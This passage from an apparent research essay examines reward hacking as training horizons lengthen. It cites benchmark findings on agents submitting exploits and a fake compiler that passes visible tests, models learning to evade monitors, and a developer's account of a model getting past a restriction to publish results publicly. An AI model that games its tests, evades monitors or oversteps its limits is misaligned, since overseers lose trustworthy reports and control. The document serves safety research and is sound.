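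The other two models in the study did not hack in this setup, which is little evidence of how they would respond to a different loophole. A planted hack has a particular length, reward and degree of visibility, and requires particular skills. An agent that ignores it may still find one that takes fewer steps, resembles its normal work more closely or earns reward gradually, like the coded summaries in the loan experiment. The trainer can plant several hacks that differ in these respects, but the test still covers only hacks like the ones the trainer thought of. If the agent uses a planted hack, the trainer learns that training at the new horizon can find and reinforce hacks of that length.

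The trainer should discard any copy of the model trained with a planted hack, because studies of emergent misalignment suggest that learning to hack in one setting can change a model's behavior in others.

### What long tasks show

The best measurements of hacking over long tasks come from tests of finished models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that checked each required feature separately, but not the held-out tests, which combined those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might require both in one query. A reference program passed both sets in every task, so a complete solution would have a gap of zero between its visible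 and held-out scores.

On tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests was 21 points. On tasks whose reference program has more than 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length.

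Length is only a rough guide, though, because it explains about a fifth of the variation in Zhao and colleagues' fitted trend (R² = 0.21). A worst case also depends on a single run and sometimes on very few tests. The database task just described has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about 9 points. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the paper's counts for the three agents add up to 1,912 but it reports a total of 2,046.

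The researchers read a sample of the programs and found that the gaps came much more often from features failing to work together than from deliberate exploits, which were rare. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its separate parts did not share information. A trainer who treated that gap as cheating would try to fix the wrong problem.

A process that selects for visible test scores can favor an exploit over a genuine solution. During a search for a good C compiler, an agent produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. It later produced a deliberate fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. The search kept the fake because it compared only the visible scores. Reinforcement learning on those scores would also favor the fake.

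Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap arose because the compiler accepted faulty programs, and the tests used in its development did not check that it rejected them. On the same task, some agents working alone had a gap of zero because their compilers did not work at all. A trainer therefore has to read the gap together with the success rate.

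Zhao and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that more capable models had smaller gaps. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the more capable ones passed more of the held-out tests. Most gaps came from features that did not work together, so this result may mainly show that more capable models write better programs. It is weak evidence that they are less inclined to cheat.

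*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating more directly. Its 20 software tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. It tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 in all. A language model then read the full record of each attempt and rated how suspicious it was.

The agent took at least one step toward an exploit in 13.8% of the attempts, across 15 of the 20 tasks. In 10.2% of the attempts, across 10 tasks, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these 132 submissions earned reward. Both rates are lower bounds, because the audit could find only exploits that left traces.

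The rate of submitted exploits ranged from 0% for MiniMax M2.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 22%. Strong models appear near both ends of the range, so ability alone does not predict whether a model will try to cheat. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps, which is consistent with these results because they measured how well programs worked, regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

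The absence of rewarded exploits is evidence that careful checking helps. Before release, the maintainers used adversarial agents to search the tasks for weaknesses and patched 12 exploits. A training environment without that work might have rewarded some of the same attempts. However, an exploit that escaped both the automatic checks and the audit would have counted as an honest success.

Desai and colleagues report that attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. This matters for a horizon curriculum because a short horizon discourages only hacks that take longer than honest work. If honest work takes 30 turns and a hack takes 10, a cap of 15 makes the hack the only way to earn the reward. Extending the horizon for such a task could reduce hacking by making honest success possible.

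Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, varied task length by chaining up to seven steps, each of which needed the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, and then rose sharply at five to an average of 8.1%. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the agents cannot check for themselves, so the chains became longer and harder to verify at the same time. The jump also depends on only about five exploits among 65 chains, with five chains per model at each length.

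At test time, Zhao and colleagues compared tasks of different lengths, Desai and colleagues used only long tasks, and Thaman varied the length of a chain. Their results suggest that a trainer should expect more opportunities and attempts to hack on long tasks. But none of these studies changed the training horizon, so they cannot show whether training at a longer horizon makes the same model more likely to hack.

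### OpenAI's account of a long-running model

Failures can also appear only after a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was instructed to post results only to an internal channel, but it spent about an hour getting past a restriction and published them on a public site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

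OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to build new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer. A new monitor checked the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

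Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

The account comes from the developer and gives no rates for the misconduct or for the monitor's success. It does not compare training horizons, so it cannot show whether longer training episodes caused the behavior. It is still of some use in planning checks for an extension. Tests designed for short episodes can miss failures that occur only when an agent persists, so the held-out tests should be as long as the work the agent will do. A trainer can also save past failures and replay them after each extension. Each replay should run several times because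 the model does not always repeat the same action.

OpenAI's later statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes efforts to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. In a horizon curriculum, safeguards would need to be ready before the first long episode, since a capable agent can cause harm while it is being checked.

### After a failed check

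If the hacking gap grows, the trainer can repair the reward, keep the shorter horizon, or add an overseer's approval for later consequences.

Repairing the reward addresses the cause and can do so with little loss of task success. When Thaman tightened the checks and limited the agents' access to files they did not need, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of test runs, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. But the models were not in training, so they could not adapt to the stricter checks. A reinforcement learning run would keep searching for whatever weaknesses remained.

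Adding more tests to the reward has less predictable effects. Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, and measured the gap with the same held-out tests as before. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help when the agent has the ability but lacks the right incentive, and can widen the gap when the task is too hard for it.

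Repairs also make the trainer's checks less reliable. Once the trainer moves a held-out test into the reward, the agent can optimize for it, and the trainer needs a new test to measure the gap. Repeatedly picking the copy with the best held-out score has the same effect, but more slowly. Wong and colleagues found that models can also learn to evade a monitor when they are penalized for the hacks it detects.

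Keeping the shorter horizon gives up whatever the agent would have gained from a longer one, and the fork provides an estimate of that loss. In the worked case, held-out success did not improve at 20 turns, so staying at 10 loses nothing on those tasks. It would lose more on tasks that cannot be finished in 10 turns. The cap in Elastic Horizon settles near the length at which Zhang and colleagues found that reward stops rising, which is a sensible place to stop for performance. But their rule doesn't account for hacking, so a hack that earns reward in longer episodes would raise the cap. A trainer could adapt the rule by counting only episodes that also pass held-out checks.

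For single-step hacks and hacks that are quicker than honest work, the trainer has to repair the reward in any case.

The remaining option is to lengthen the episodes but add an overseer's approval, as in MONA. The main drawback is the overseer's workload. In the worked case, one copy takes 81,000 turns, which would take a person 675 hours to judge at 30 seconds per turn. Judging three stages per episode would reduce the work to about 145 hours, but it would also make each step larger, so shorter hacks could fit inside a single step. A language model could do the judging to save human time, but its errors would become part of the reward.

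Approval also rules out good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate, so it is a poor choice when the hack is known and easy to fix. It makes more sense when the trainer sees the gap growing but cannot find the cause. The trainer should still fork the saved model again under the new method and check that held-out success does not collapse.

### The missing experiment

A fork can show whether one extension is safe for one model. To learn whether a short start protects against hacking in general, researchers would need to train at least three groups from the same starting model:

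- One group would train at the short horizon throughout.
- One would train at the long horizon throughout.
- One would train at the short horizon and then at the long one.

All three groups would use the same tasks and total compute. Comparing the last two groups would show what the short start contributed, while comparing the first and last would show the effect of the extension, as in a fork.

When total compute is matched, the group that switches to the long horizon spends less time there than the group that starts there, so it may hack less only because it has had less time to find the hack. The researchers could solve this by also training the switched group further, until it has spent as long at the long horizon as the other group.

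The tasks should contain hacks of known length. If the horizons are 10 and 20 turns, a five-turn hack could appear in all three groups, which would confirm that the agents can learn to hack in this environment. A 15-turn hack could earn reward only in the groups that reach the 20-turn horizon. If agents in the switched group used the short hack before the extension and the long one soon after, that would suggest that the early habit had spread to the longer hack.

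The closest experiment so far varies the order of the problems instead of the horizon. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts hack. Onset came earlier when models started with easy problems than under many of the other orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with the hack. A horizon curriculum also leaves the hardest work until last, so it may share this weakness.

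The order of the problems could help as well as harm. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that uses a few earlier runs to predict when hacking will begin, and used it to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. This is good evidence that a curriculum can affect when hacking begins even when the model, problems and reward stay the same, but it does not show that hacking would never have taken over.

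The study also shows that the experiment needs several seeds, because runs with identical settings varied so much that the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others by about 24% on average. The rate of hacking before training also predicted the onset poorly, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Measuring how often the saved model hacks therefore cannot replace the fork.

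This comparison is feasible for small models. The 325 runs took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours, or 28 per run, so ten seeds for each of the three groups would take roughly 830 GPU-hours on similarly sized tasks. Long episodes with tools would take more. Ten seeds per group could reveal only a large difference, such as hacking in every run of one group and in half the runs of another.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also leaves hacking over many turns to future work, and suggests that it may be worse over longer horizons. The three groups would test this directly. If the switched group hacked as often and as soon after reaching the long horizon as the group that started there, the short stage would have given no protection. If it hacked just as often but later, the short stage would have delayed the hacking, and a trainer could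 use the length of the delay to decide how long to train after an extension. If it did not hack by the end of a long run, early habits would have lasted for that model and those hacks. If it hacked sooner than the group that started at the long horizon, that would suggest the short stage had taught it shortcuts.
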